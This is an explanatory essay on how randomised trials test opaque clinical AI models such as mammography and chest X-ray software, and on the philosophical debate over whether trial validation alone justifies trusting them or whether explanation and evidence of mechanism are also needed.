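# Randomised trials of clinical AI and the case for trusting opaque models

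## Opaque models in the clinic and how they are tested

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in data about a patient, such as an X-ray or a set of blood results, and returns a score, a label or a warning for a clinician to act on. Most current products that read images learned to recognise a tumour, for example, from many past cases rather than from rules that people wrote. The result is usually an opaque model, or black box, which means that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output well enough to check it. Hospitals use such models despite their opacity. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) counted 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 2025, 78% of them for radiology. Some opaque models have also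 improved results in randomised trials, which assign patients, clinicians or sites to an intervention or a comparator by chance, but there is disagreement about how much such results prove.

Breast screening is a typical case. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, ran a commercial program, Transpara, alongside the usual two radiologists at six German screening sites. Transpara marks suspicious regions, scores each from 1 to 100, and gives the whole examination a score from 1 to 10. An examination gets a 10 if any region scores 60 or above, and in this study a 10 sent the images to a meeting of radiologists even if both readers had passed them. Neither reader flagged the mammogram of one 69-year-old woman, but the software gave a region of her left breast a 64, so her images went to the meeting. The radiologists there saw an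 architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the tissue, and further tests showed an invasive cancer.

The software had given the radiologists a location and a number, but not which features of the image had produced the number. It had also labelled the spot differently, as a mass. The radiologists were right to act on the output in this woman's case, but of the 1,223 examinations that scored 10 in the study, only 102 turned out to involve cancer. They therefore had to reject most of the examinations the software flagged without knowing why it had flagged them. They also found 13 cancers that the software had scored below 10.

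### How an image classifier learns

Transpara is a convolutional neural network, a standard design for software that reads images. It takes in a mammogram as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The network slides small filters across the grid, and each filter multiplies neighbouring pixels by a set of weights and adds up the results. Many more layers follow, each applying filters to the output of the layer before, and the last layer produces a score. The weights are the model's parameters, and they start out random, so the first scores are useless.

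To train the model, developers feed in an image with a known answer, often from a biopsy, and measure how far the score is from that answer. This distance is called the loss. They then use calculus to work out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the loss, adjust all the weights a little accordingly, and move on to the next images. If f_θ(x) is the score for image x under parameters θ, and y is the right answer, the aim is to find the θ that minimises the average loss L(f_θ(x), y) over the training images.

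The archives are large and imbalanced. *Reducing false-positive biopsies with deep neural networks* (2020) describes one with 229,426 examinations, split into 80% for training, 10% for validation during development and 10% for a final test. The training set contained 808,730 images without a lesion and 1,648 with a malignant one. Radiologists had outlined the lesions pixel by pixel. The network in *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) learned from both pixel-level labels and labels for the whole breast. Neither kind of label includes the reason for a diagnosis. An outline shows where the cancer is, but the network can use anything in the pixels that reduces the loss.

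An engineer can print out every parameter of a trained model, but the printout explains very little. No single weight stands for a lump or a spiky margin, because each weight multiplies some intermediate quantity whose meaning depends on thousands of other weights, and its influence changes from image to image. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, attributes the opacity to the number of parameters, the nonlinear structure of the models and their lack of explicit medical knowledge. Grote also adopts the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between not knowing how a model works as a whole (functional opacity) and not knowing how it reached one particular output (run opacity). The radiologists in Germany faced run opacity when they looked at the 64. Commercial secrecy adds to the problem, since the details of Transpara's training data are proprietary, but full disclosure would not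 make the weights readable. A radiologist also cannot safely infer the model's reason from what she would have noticed herself, because image networks tend to rely on texture more than shape, and people do the reverse.

### Accuracy, benefit and reliance

A hospital might ask whether a model is accurate, whether using it improves care, and what it relies on. The answers can differ, as they did in a project of the mid-1990s that Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, looked back on in 2015. The project set out to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which simply adds up weighted patient characteristics. (The AUC is the probability that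 a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not; guessing gives 0.5.)

A cruder system in the same project that produced readable rules learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they did better than average. A hospital that used the prediction to keep them out of intensive care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. The team concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, and chose logistic regression, which had also learned it but let them correct it by changing a single weight.

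So the most accurate models probably relied on a pattern that no clinician would accept as a reason to send someone home, and using them would probably have hurt people. Both judgements were inferences, because nobody had identified the pattern directly in the networks or run a trial. The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they held back from using the models because they could not tell what else might need fixing.

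A model can even become more accurate because it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital reserves it for those with the best predicted survival, using a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but respond better to radiotherapy.

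Suppose, using invented figures, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and that 70% of these live six months with or without treatment. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% live that long with treatment and 25% without. While everyone receives radiotherapy, growth rate predicts survival with an AUC of about 0.65. After the hospital restricts treatment to the slow-growing group, 15 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months, yet the AUC rises to about 0.73, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would count the change as a success. Conversely, a model can look less accurate after it directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients, because fewer of them then have the bad outcome.

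### Measures of accuracy and what they stand in for

Accuracy has several measures, and their values diverge when a disease is rare. The table shows results for 1,000 women in AI-supported breast screening, with figures close to those of the Swedish MASAI trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's recalls and detected cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

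| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for further tests | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Not recalled | 2 | 977 | 979 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening detects, here 6 of 8, or 75% (80.5% in the trial, before rounding to whole women). Specificity is the share of women without cancer who are not recalled, 977 of 992, or 98.5%. The recall rate is the share of all screened women who are recalled, 2.1%. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, 6 of 21, or 29%. Even with a specificity of 98.5%, about seven in ten recalled women do not have cancer, because women without cancer outnumber women with it by more than a hundred to one.

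None of these figures is a health outcome. A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures to compare its arms, and a surrogate endpoint is a measure, such as cancers detected, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. Most trials in the field use surrogates. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of their 1,357 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials the primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, and in three it was an outcome such as mortality, serious illness or quality of life. The count of 34 may be somewhat low, because they found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, which could miss trials that began after clearance.

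AI can improve an intermediate measure without improving later ones. LungIMPACT, a trial in five English hospital trusts, randomly assigned the days on which software moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. The software rated the X-ray abnormal for 503 of the 558 people later diagnosed with lung cancer. The median wait for a report was 34 hours on prioritised days and 47 hours on other days. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both arms, and the median time to diagnosis was 44 days against 46, a difference that chance could easily explain. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that the hospitals lacked the capacity to turn earlier reports into earlier scans. Time to diagnosis, one of the trial's two primary outcomes, is itself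 only a proxy for survival.

### What randomisation, blinding and margins do

If a hospital compared patients whose scans went through an AI system with patients whose scans did not, the groups might differ in age, income or how ill they were to begin with. Any of these could produce a difference in outcomes that looked like an effect of the software. Random assignment guards against this because, as Genin and Grote (2021) explain in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, it makes the factors that influence a patient's prognosis at the start statistically independent of the patient's trial arm. This includes factors that nobody thought to measure.

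Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y₁ under AI-supported care and Y₀ under usual care. Only one of them can be observed, so the effect on a single patient, Y₁ − Y₀, cannot be measured. But in a randomised trial, the mean outcome in each arm estimates what the mean would have been if the whole group had received that arm's care. The difference between the two means is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, meaning that it would be correct on average over many repetitions of the trial. The estimate from any one trial can differ from the true effect by chance, and the confidence interval shows roughly by how much.

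This reasoning does not depend on how the intervention works, so it applies to a drug, a surgical technique or a network with millions of unreadable weights. Much of the case for trusting validated black boxes rests on this.

Randomisation makes the arms comparable only at the start. A clinician who knows that a patient is in the control arm may compensate with extra care or try to outperform the AI. Blinding, which keeps people from knowing who is in which arm, protects against this, but it is hard to hide software from the person who uses it. Of the seven completed trials that Genin and Grote reviewed, one was double-blind, and it needed a sham AI to do this. Blinding also doesn't correct for differences in skill between clinicians. Five of the seven trials enrolled between four and eight clinicians, few enough that chance could put most of the experienced ones in the same arm.

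Many AI trials aim to show only that care with the software is no worse than care without it, which a health service may accept if the software saves radiologists' time. No trial can prove two rates exactly equal, so investigators fix a non-inferiority margin in advance, the largest worsening they would tolerate, and check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Gommers and colleagues report a margin of 20% for interval cancers in MASAI. The control arm had 1.76 per 1,000 women and the AI arm 1.55, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the AI arm was non-inferior, but the interval also contains 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The choice of margin is a value judgement as much as a statistical one, because at the control arm's rate a 20% increase means about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000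 women.

### From the archive to the trial

A randomised trial normally comes late in the testing of a model. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes a typical sequence. Developers first test the model on old records, then on records from other places and periods. The next stage is silent deployment, in which the model runs on live patient data while its outputs stay hidden from those giving care. A small study with clinicians follows, then the randomised trial, then surveillance in routine use. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* retrospectively tested the software version used in the MASAI trial on mammograms that had not been used to train it.

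Many products have not been tested in a randomised trial. Among eye-screening systems, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found a randomised trial of LumineticsCore, but the best published evidence it found for OphtAI was retrospective, and it found no published evidence for DeepDee.

The order of these steps partly reflects evidence-based medicine, a movement that asks doctors to base decisions on systematic clinical research and grades that research by study design. Its usual hierarchy puts systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top, followed by single trials, then observational studies, with expert opinion and reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom. Philosophers have criticised this ranking on several grounds. Genin and Grote cite critics who doubt the rationale for randomisation, question whether an average effect carries over to other patients,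 or hold that a causal claim also needs evidence of a mechanism.

If we accept the evidence hierarchy as it stands, knowledge of what a model responds to ranks low, below a good trial of the model in use. The natural conclusion is the Validation View, which is that adequate testing of safety and reliability is enough to justify using an opaque model's output. On the Explanation View, a clinician also needs an explanation of why the model produced that output. The two views disagree about whether evidence that a model improves care can make it unnecessary to know what the model relies on.

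## The philosophical case for and against trusting validated black boxes

The philosopher Alex John London gave the Validation View its most influential defence in 2019. London started from existing medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. London called such decisions "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" because doctors often lack a good theory of the disease, know that a treatment is associated with a result without knowing the causes in between, and cannot see how the treatment works. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, point out that opaque models share all three properties.

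Premise 1: Doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works, because nobody understands the disease or the drug well enough.

Premise 2: They are still justified in using the treatment if rigorous trials have shown that it helps.

Premise 3: An opaque model is like such a treatment in the respects that matter.

Conclusion: Doctors are justified in using an opaque model if equally rigorous testing has shown that it helps with the task in question.

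London proposed that regulators approve a model only for a named use, as they approve a drug for a named condition. The model would first be tested on varied data, then compared with standard care in trials with endpoints that matter to patients. In the FDA count described earlier, only three devices had a registered trial with a primary endpoint of that kind. So even if the argument is sound, it justifies much less of current practice than it may seem to.

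London also argued that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that researchers expected to protect them, but more of them developed cancer and died than in the control arm. These cases show that a treatment with a plausible explanation still needs a trial, but not that a trial is enough without an explanation, as the Validation View requires. That further claim depends on Premise 2, which supporters of the Russo-Williamson thesis would want to qualify because they hold that establishing causation in medicine normally requires evidence of a mechanism as well as a correlation.

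The pneumonia models are a good test of the argument. London argues that a model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk was correct about their risk under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed care. London would restrict models to tested uses, and Ratti and Zuchowski add that proper documentation of the data would have revealed the mismatch. This diagnosis seems right, but the researchers noticed the problem because they could read one system's rules. Testing the neural networks for triage in a trial might also have exposed it, but only after hospitals had sent some asthmatic patients home.

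Refusing to use black boxes can also harm patients. In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra argues that readable models depend largely on what people already understand about a disease, and that this understanding is unlikely to grow as fast as data and computing power. If so, insisting on readable models would mean missing diagnoses that black boxes would catch. Mishra accepts that the size of this trade-off is disputed.

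### Sufficient validation and necessary explanation

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, states the two views as conditions for using a black-box output. On the Validation View, a clinician may use the output if the device has passed the tests that medicine sets for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she may use it only if she has a post hoc explanation that enables her to understand it.

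The views conflict over whether to trust a validated model that comes with no explanation. Both could be false, because a doctor might need something beyond validation that isn't an explanation, such as evidence that the model works with her hospital's scanner. Holm defends the Explanation View, mainly for decisions that doctors and patients make together.

### Computational reliabilism

London's concern is whether using a model helps patients. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask when a doctor may believe a model's output. They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a tree ahead without knowing any optics. Computational reliabilism applies this to algorithms. In their example, a black box called dose-AI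 calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff are justified in trusting a dose if dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can trace the calculation.

Durán and Jongsma accept four indicators that a system is reliable, which come from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can verify the program against known solutions and validate it against experimental data. They can also test whether a result is an artefact of how they built the model, examine the system's history of successful and failed implementations, and draw on expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma suggest transparency as a further indicator and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

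None of these four indicators has to be a randomised trial, so a model could do well on all of them without anyone knowing whether it helps patients. Grote marks this difference by calling London an outcome reliabilist and placing Durán and Jongsma closer to process reliabilism. Grote also finds Durán and Jongsma's account too vague. Their formal claim is only that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. A model slightly better than a bad enough predecessor would meet that standard. Doctors would need to know how accurate and robust a model must be, and the account does not specify this.

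Later work has widened the list. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, divides the indicators into technical performance, scientific practice and the social scrutiny of results, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds the ability of people and AI to do better together than either does alone. To show why technical performance is not enough, Durán cites a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from about 1,850 identity photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.954, and its performance fell to chance when they shuffled the labels, as it should if the network had found a real pattern. Durán argues that its outputs still don't justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because nothing in the study of crime supports reading criminality from a face. The example is less worrying for cancer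 screening than it may look, because a biopsy is a good measure of cancer, whereas a conviction is a poor measure of a criminal nature, if there is such a thing.

Even a justified belief in a prediction does not settle how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine a reliable algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Doctors who all believe the prediction could still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. A randomised trial can help with this decision by assigning such babies to early antibiotics or watchful waiting, which would show roughly how many infections early treatment prevents and how many side effects it causes. Somebody would still have to judge whether the infections prevented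 justify the side effects.

### Explanations after the fact

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can do better. Developers usually explain an opaque model by applying a second algorithm to it, and Durán and Jongsma object that this algorithm is opaque too, so it needs explaining in turn. Their objection does not apply to every method, because some use a simple formula that anyone with a little statistics can read. However, it remains unclear whether the formula matches the model.

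For medical images, the usual way to explain a model's output is a saliency map, which colours the parts of the scan that most affected that output. The map doesn't show which feature in those parts mattered. If the map of a mammogram is brightest over a lump, the model may have responded to the lump's edge, to the texture around it, or to something radiologists have no name for. Holm calls this the interpretability gap and warns that the doctor will probably assume the model responded to whatever she herself finds suspicious.

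The map may also suggest a reason that was not the model's actual one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that some mismatch is unavoidable, since an explanation completely faithful to the model would be the model itself. In practice the mismatch can be large. Grote describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps of trained networks with maps of networks that had random weights and had learned nothing. The maps often did not differ. Another team later found the same with models for medical diagnosis.

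Holm replies with an example from physics. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas by assuming that its molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. The assumption is false, but the law still helps people understand real gases, and a simplified account of a network might help people understand the network. The example does show that an explanation can be useful without being completely faithful. However, physicists have measured real gases at high pressures and low temperatures, so they know roughly where the law breaks down. Holm accepts that explanation methods have yet to meet the standards of validated scientific models. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one is also a poor candidate for an idealisation, because it hardly depends on what the network has learned.

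A different defence is that explanations can help doctors even when they are inaccurate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which saliency maps made teams of radiologists and AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than the black box alone. The radiologists were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The paper also acknowledges studies in which explanations made people over-rely on a model or made their joint performance worse. This defence does not give the Explanation View enough support, because it treats an explanation as part of the intervention, to be kept if experiments show that it helps. A supporter of the Validation View would treat it the same way.

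### Is validation enough?

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that doctors should not rely on explanations of individual outputs. They called instead for rigorous validation across diverse populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not worse off. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, replied that this is a false choice. They agreed that every model needs thorough evaluation and that explanations cannot replace trials, but they thought validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of the tools they use.

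Their most practical point is that explanations can be useful before a trial begins. Trials are slow and expensive, and many treatments fail in them. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something clinically implausible, developers can drop the model before any patient is exposed to it. Explanations could also help investigators decide which patient characteristics to compare between the arms. But developers who reject implausible models could also discard one that had found a real sign of disease unknown to medicine. Grote notes that such a sign can be hard to tell from an artefact because medical knowledge is incomplete.

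Cinà and colleagues also limit the objection about the interpretability gap to certain kinds of input. A doctor can interpret a blood glucose level but not a single pixel. If an explanation shows that a risk score depended mainly on glucose and body mass index, the doctor can consider whether that makes sense for the patient. So explanations may be more useful for models that read health records than for the mammogram-reading models tested in most of the large trials.

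They also reject London's comparison with drugs. They observe that anyone can swallow a tablet, but only trained staff may operate a radiography machine, because complex tools fail in ways that users have to control. Durán and Jongsma use scanners to make the opposite point, noting that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI although many could not explain how it works. Both observations are correct. An operator needs to know when the machine is likely to go wrong, which may require only a little physics. But people often don't know when an image network is likely to go wrong.

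### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin proposes avoiding black boxes and building models that people can understand from the start. Grote compares this approach with post hoc explanation and reliabilism by how well each helps to establish that a model will work in other settings, and how well it helps doctors decide when to overrule the model. Saliency maps, a form of post hoc explanation, can reveal an obvious case of shortcut learning, but they cover one image at a time and reveal little about the model as a whole. They may also add to a doctor's mental load without resolving her doubt. Reliabilism relies on proper testing, but Grote argues that London's version leaves the doctor little to do except defer to the model.

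Grote prefers a moderate form of interpretability by design. Simple models such as decision trees are unlikely to match deep networks on images, so the better prospect is a deep network with readable parts. The main example is a mammography model that Barnett and colleagues published in 2021. It compares the edge of a lump with typical edges learned from radiologists' markings, and its training penalised it for using irrelevant parts of the image. A radiologist can see which earlier examples the model matched to the new lump. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91.

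Grote admits that nobody had compared this model with an unrestricted network or shown that it reduces doctors' errors. Such a model would also be harder to build for diseases whose signs doctors have not worked out. Grote's preference rests partly on a value judgement that in medicine, a stable model people understand is better than one that performs brilliantly but can go badly wrong. That judgement is reasonable when neither model has been tested, but harder to defend if the opaque one has improved patients' outcomes in a trial and the readable one has not been tested on patients.

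### Where the drug analogy weakens

Premise 3 is the most doubtful step in London's argument. Grote argues that drug trial results carry over to ordinary practice better than results from trials of models, as long as the drug trials included the relevant groups of patients. A model can lose accuracy when it is used in another hospital in the same city.

One reason for the difference is that a tablet of aspirin contains the same molecule in every pharmacy, whereas developers can retrain a model or release a new version under the same name. Even an unchanged model gets different inputs when a hospital replaces its scanner. Another reason is that drug developers vary the dose and measure how the effect changes, so they know roughly where the benefit begins and where the harm becomes too great. The closest equivalent in a model is its threshold, such as the score of 10 in the German screening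 study. Raising the threshold predictably reduces the number of flagged scans, but no comparable scale measures how far a new hospital's images can depart from the training images before the model fails.

Doctors also tend to know more about a drug than London's examples suggest. Psychiatrists cannot say exactly how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body and that it becomes toxic at levels not far above the effective ones. They therefore test kidney function and measure lithium in the blood, and they can identify patients for whom a trial's average result is a bad guide. A radiologist has no equivalent test for a mammogram read by an opaque model. Doctors can know that failing kidneys are a reason for caution without fully understanding how lithium works. This remains true even if pharmacological theories are often wrong, as London could answer, or if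 the full action of a molecule may be as hard to follow as a large model, as Ratti and Zuchowski suggest.

These differences weaken inferences from a well-run trial to other settings, but they do not undermine the trial as evidence about the setting in which it took place.

### The analogy as a guide to method

Ratti and Zuchowski defend the analogy between drugs and models by claiming less for it. Some analogies are predictive. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned that other planets might be inhabited because they resemble the Earth in several ways. Read as a predictive analogy, London's argument would predict that trials can establish the reliability of models because they do so for drugs, which are also opaque. Ratti and Zuchowski object that opacity does not imply that trials will work, even for drugs, and that people learned from experience that drug trials do.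 They therefore call the analogy generative, meaning that it suggests a method to try. They compare it to the physicist George Gamow's proposal to treat the relation between DNA and proteins as a problem in code-breaking, which gave biologists a way to investigate it. On this reading, the analogy suggests how to collect evidence on whether doctors may trust validated black boxes, but does not prove that they may.

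The plan is based on drug development, where researchers test a molecule as part of an "intervention ensemble" that also includes the dose and timing, the kind of patient and the outcome. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a "learning ensemble" for models. It would record the conditions in which a model works, such as its users, equipment and data sources, and how well it performs, including in subgroups of patients. It would also record whether the model's output serves the intended purpose, a test the pneumonia networks would have failed.

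A good ensemble supports two kinds of reliability. Ensemble-reliability is a model's tendency to give adequate outputs in its original context, and use-reliability is its tendency to do so in a new one. London's argument is much stronger for ensemble-reliability. To assess use-reliability, a hospital has to judge whether its conditions are similar enough to the original ones, using information the ensemble is supposed to provide.

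Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that transparency is redundant, because good documentation can manage the risks of opacity without removing it. Two of their own examples suggest otherwise. One is a 2020 study that reported detecting cancers from traces of microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy. Other researchers later showed that errors in the data invalidated the result. One warning sign was that the model had picked out microbes never reported in humans, some of them from extreme environments, which anyone could see was odd because the model's inputs had names. The other example is a model that diagnoses Covid-19 from symptoms and becomes less accurate as the virus mutates. Ratti and Zuchowski acknowledge that people can anticipate this failure only if they know which symptoms the model uses, or can connect what it has learned to medical knowledge of the disease.

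The same applies to judging whether two hospitals are similar. Hospitals always differ in many ways, and which differences matter depends on what the model responds to. A hospital can avoid this problem by testing the model on its own patients, which doesn't require knowing which features the model uses. But the hospital is then relying on its own evidence, and the original trial serves mainly as a reason to run the test.

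## Do trials need evidence of mechanism as well?

London's argument relies on the premise that a rigorous trial can justify a treatment nobody understands. In 2007 the philosophers of science Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that causal claims in the health sciences need more support than this. In their view, scientists establish such claims with two kinds of evidence together: evidence that the effect depends statistically on the cause, and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. In 2014 Brendan Clarke and colleagues, who included both of them, gave the Russo-Williamson thesis a more exact form. To establish that A causes B in medicine, one normally needs to establish two things:

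- A and B are suitably correlated. Typically this means that they remain probabilistically dependent when we hold B's other known causes, C, fixed, so that P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | C).
- Some underlying mechanism links A to B and can account for the difference that A makes to B.

On one view, establishing that one thing causes another normally requires evidence of both a correlation that holds after controlling for confounders and a mechanism linking the two. If the proposed cause is having software read a woman's mammogram and the effect is the detection of a cancer, the confounders would include her age and the density of her breasts. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, describes a mechanism as an arrangement of entities whose activities produce the thing we want to explain. There are exceptions, such as a death that results from a failure to treat, where no process runs from the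 cause because the cause is something that did not happen.

One argument for the thesis is that doctors use causal claims both to predict, which requires a correlation, and to explain, which requires a mechanism. A hospital that only wants to know whether its patients will do better could reply that it needs only the prediction. The stronger argument is that causation is only one possible reason for a correlation. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, list others, including chance, confounding, biased selection of patients and a search through the data for anything that looks significant. If A does cause B, there must be a mechanism, so evidence of one makes the rival explanations less likely.

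Russo and Williamson illustrated the thesis with childbed fever. Deaths fell after Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in 1847, but the medical profession accepted the connection only after germ theory supplied a mechanism. Doctors should have washed their hands sooner, but this is consistent with the thesis, because establishing a claim is harder than having good reason to act on it. For Jones and colleagues, establishing a claim requires high confidence in it and high confidence that further research will not undermine it. A hospital could therefore be justified in using a tool whose benefit nobody has established in this sense, even if the thesis is true. London's premise is about justified use, so it conflicts with the thesis less than it first appears to.

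### Can a trial be evidence of a mechanism?

Supporters now call the general theory Evidential Pluralism, and Jones and colleagues divide it into two claims. Object pluralism is the thesis that one has to establish both a correlation and a mechanism. Study pluralism is the advice to examine mechanistic studies as well as studies that compare outcomes. A mechanistic study tests for some feature of the mechanism and can have almost any design, including a laboratory experiment, a simulation or a randomised trial.

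This distinction lets Wilde answer an objection from Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, who points out that doctors have rightly accepted many treatments based on comparative trials alone. Wilde replies that such trials can also establish that a mechanism exists. If enough well-run trials find a large effect, and investigators can rule out every other plausible explanation, the treatment must be causing the effect through some mechanism, even if nobody knows what it is.

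The reply saves the thesis by weakening it. Nobody has to look inside a black box before accepting a good trial, but there is still a reason to look for mechanisms when a trial has left another explanation open. Wilde gives the example of a treatment for chronic hepatitis C in which polyethylene glycol is attached to one of the drugs. Patients in trials did better on the new version, but bias in the trials could have explained the difference. Independent evidence of how the modified drug acts against the virus made that explanation less likely. A meta-analysis also found that homeopathic treatments did better than placebo, but nobody has established a mechanism for them, and Wilde concludes that their effectiveness has not been established either.

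A sceptic could reach the same conclusion about homeopathy by arguing that it was so improbable from the start that a few positive trials should not persuade anyone. Either way, the judgement depends on knowledge from outside the trials. AI tools are in a better position than homeopathy because it is easy to see how a mark on a screen could change what a radiologist does.

The philosopher John Worrall argues that randomised trials can still be confounded. Randomisation makes a serious imbalance in any one characteristic unlikely, but patients differ in so many ways that some imbalance is almost certain. If 100 independent characteristics each have a 5% chance of a noticeable imbalance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. However, many imbalances cancel out, and the confidence interval allows for their combined effect, because investigators calculate it from how much outcomes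 vary, whatever the cause. In a screening trial of 100,000 women, that combined effect is likely to be small. Evidence of mechanism is more useful against problems that a larger trial would not fix, such as clinicians treating the two arms differently.

### How EBM+ grades the evidence

EBM+ turns the thesis into a procedure for reviewing evidence. As Wilde describes it, reviewers first grade the body of clinical studies as high, moderate, low or very low in quality. They then give a status to the claim that the treatment and the outcome are correlated, and another to the claim that some mechanism links them. The seven possible statuses are established, provisionally established, arguably true, speculative, arguably false, provisionally ruled out and ruled out. A claim is established if high-quality evidence warrants high confidence in it, and provisionally established if moderate-quality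 evidence does. The causal claim receives the lower of the two statuses:

status(A causes B) = min{status(correlation), status(mechanism)}

If the clinical studies are inconclusive, reviewers state a specific hypothesis about the mechanism and look for studies that test its parts. They judge each study by its methods, how well the researchers carried them out, and its results. Jones and colleagues add that a hypothesis is only as well established as its weakest part. They also object to evidence hierarchies that put "mechanistic studies" near the bottom, because the label describes what a study investigates, not how well it does so.

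Their main example is a review by two of them of laws that required people to wear face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The hypothesis was that the laws made more people wear masks and that masks reduced the spread of the virus. The reviewers judged the second part established but the first only provisionally established, because the studies covered too few countries, so the whole hypothesis was provisionally established. However, studies comparing places with and without such laws made them more confident that some mechanism linked the laws to reduced spread. They therefore raised that more general claim to established, along with the claim that the laws caused the reduction.

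Supporters would say that each kind of evidence made up for weaknesses in the other. A critic could say that the comparative studies counted twice, once for the correlation and once for the mechanism. If the same studies can raise the status of both claims, the minimum rule is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The example is still useful for clinical AI. The first part of the hypothesis concerns how people respond to a rule, so EBM+ evidently accepts mechanisms that involve institutions as well as those that involve cells.

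### Objections to EBM+

Reasoning from mechanisms has often misled doctors. Howick's examples include bloodletting, putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, and drugs that corrected irregular heartbeats but did not save lives. Another philosopher, Miriam Solomon, explains that such errors recur because an account of a mechanism usually leaves out other mechanisms that interfere with it, yet seems complete. The defenders of EBM+ reply that their thesis does not allow relying on a mechanism alone. A trial can show whether the treatment has a net effect once all the interfering mechanisms have acted. This is a good reply, but like London's examples, it shows only that evidence of mechanism is not enough without trials. The case for requiring evidence of mechanism in addition to trials has to rest on the argument about rival explanations.

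A more practical worry is that reviewers could not find and assess all the relevant mechanistic studies. In *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+*, Williamson (2020) acknowledges finding very few systematic attempts to do so for treatments. The best example is the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses whether substances and other exposures cause cancer. When it reviewed three chemicals in March 2018, it assigned 15 people to the mechanistic studies and 10 to the studies of humans. Preparation took about a year, and finishing the report took more than a year after that. The agency has completed over a thousand evaluations, so the work is possible. Williamson adds that EBM+ would usually require less work, since it needs a full review of mechanisms only when clinical studies do not settle the question.

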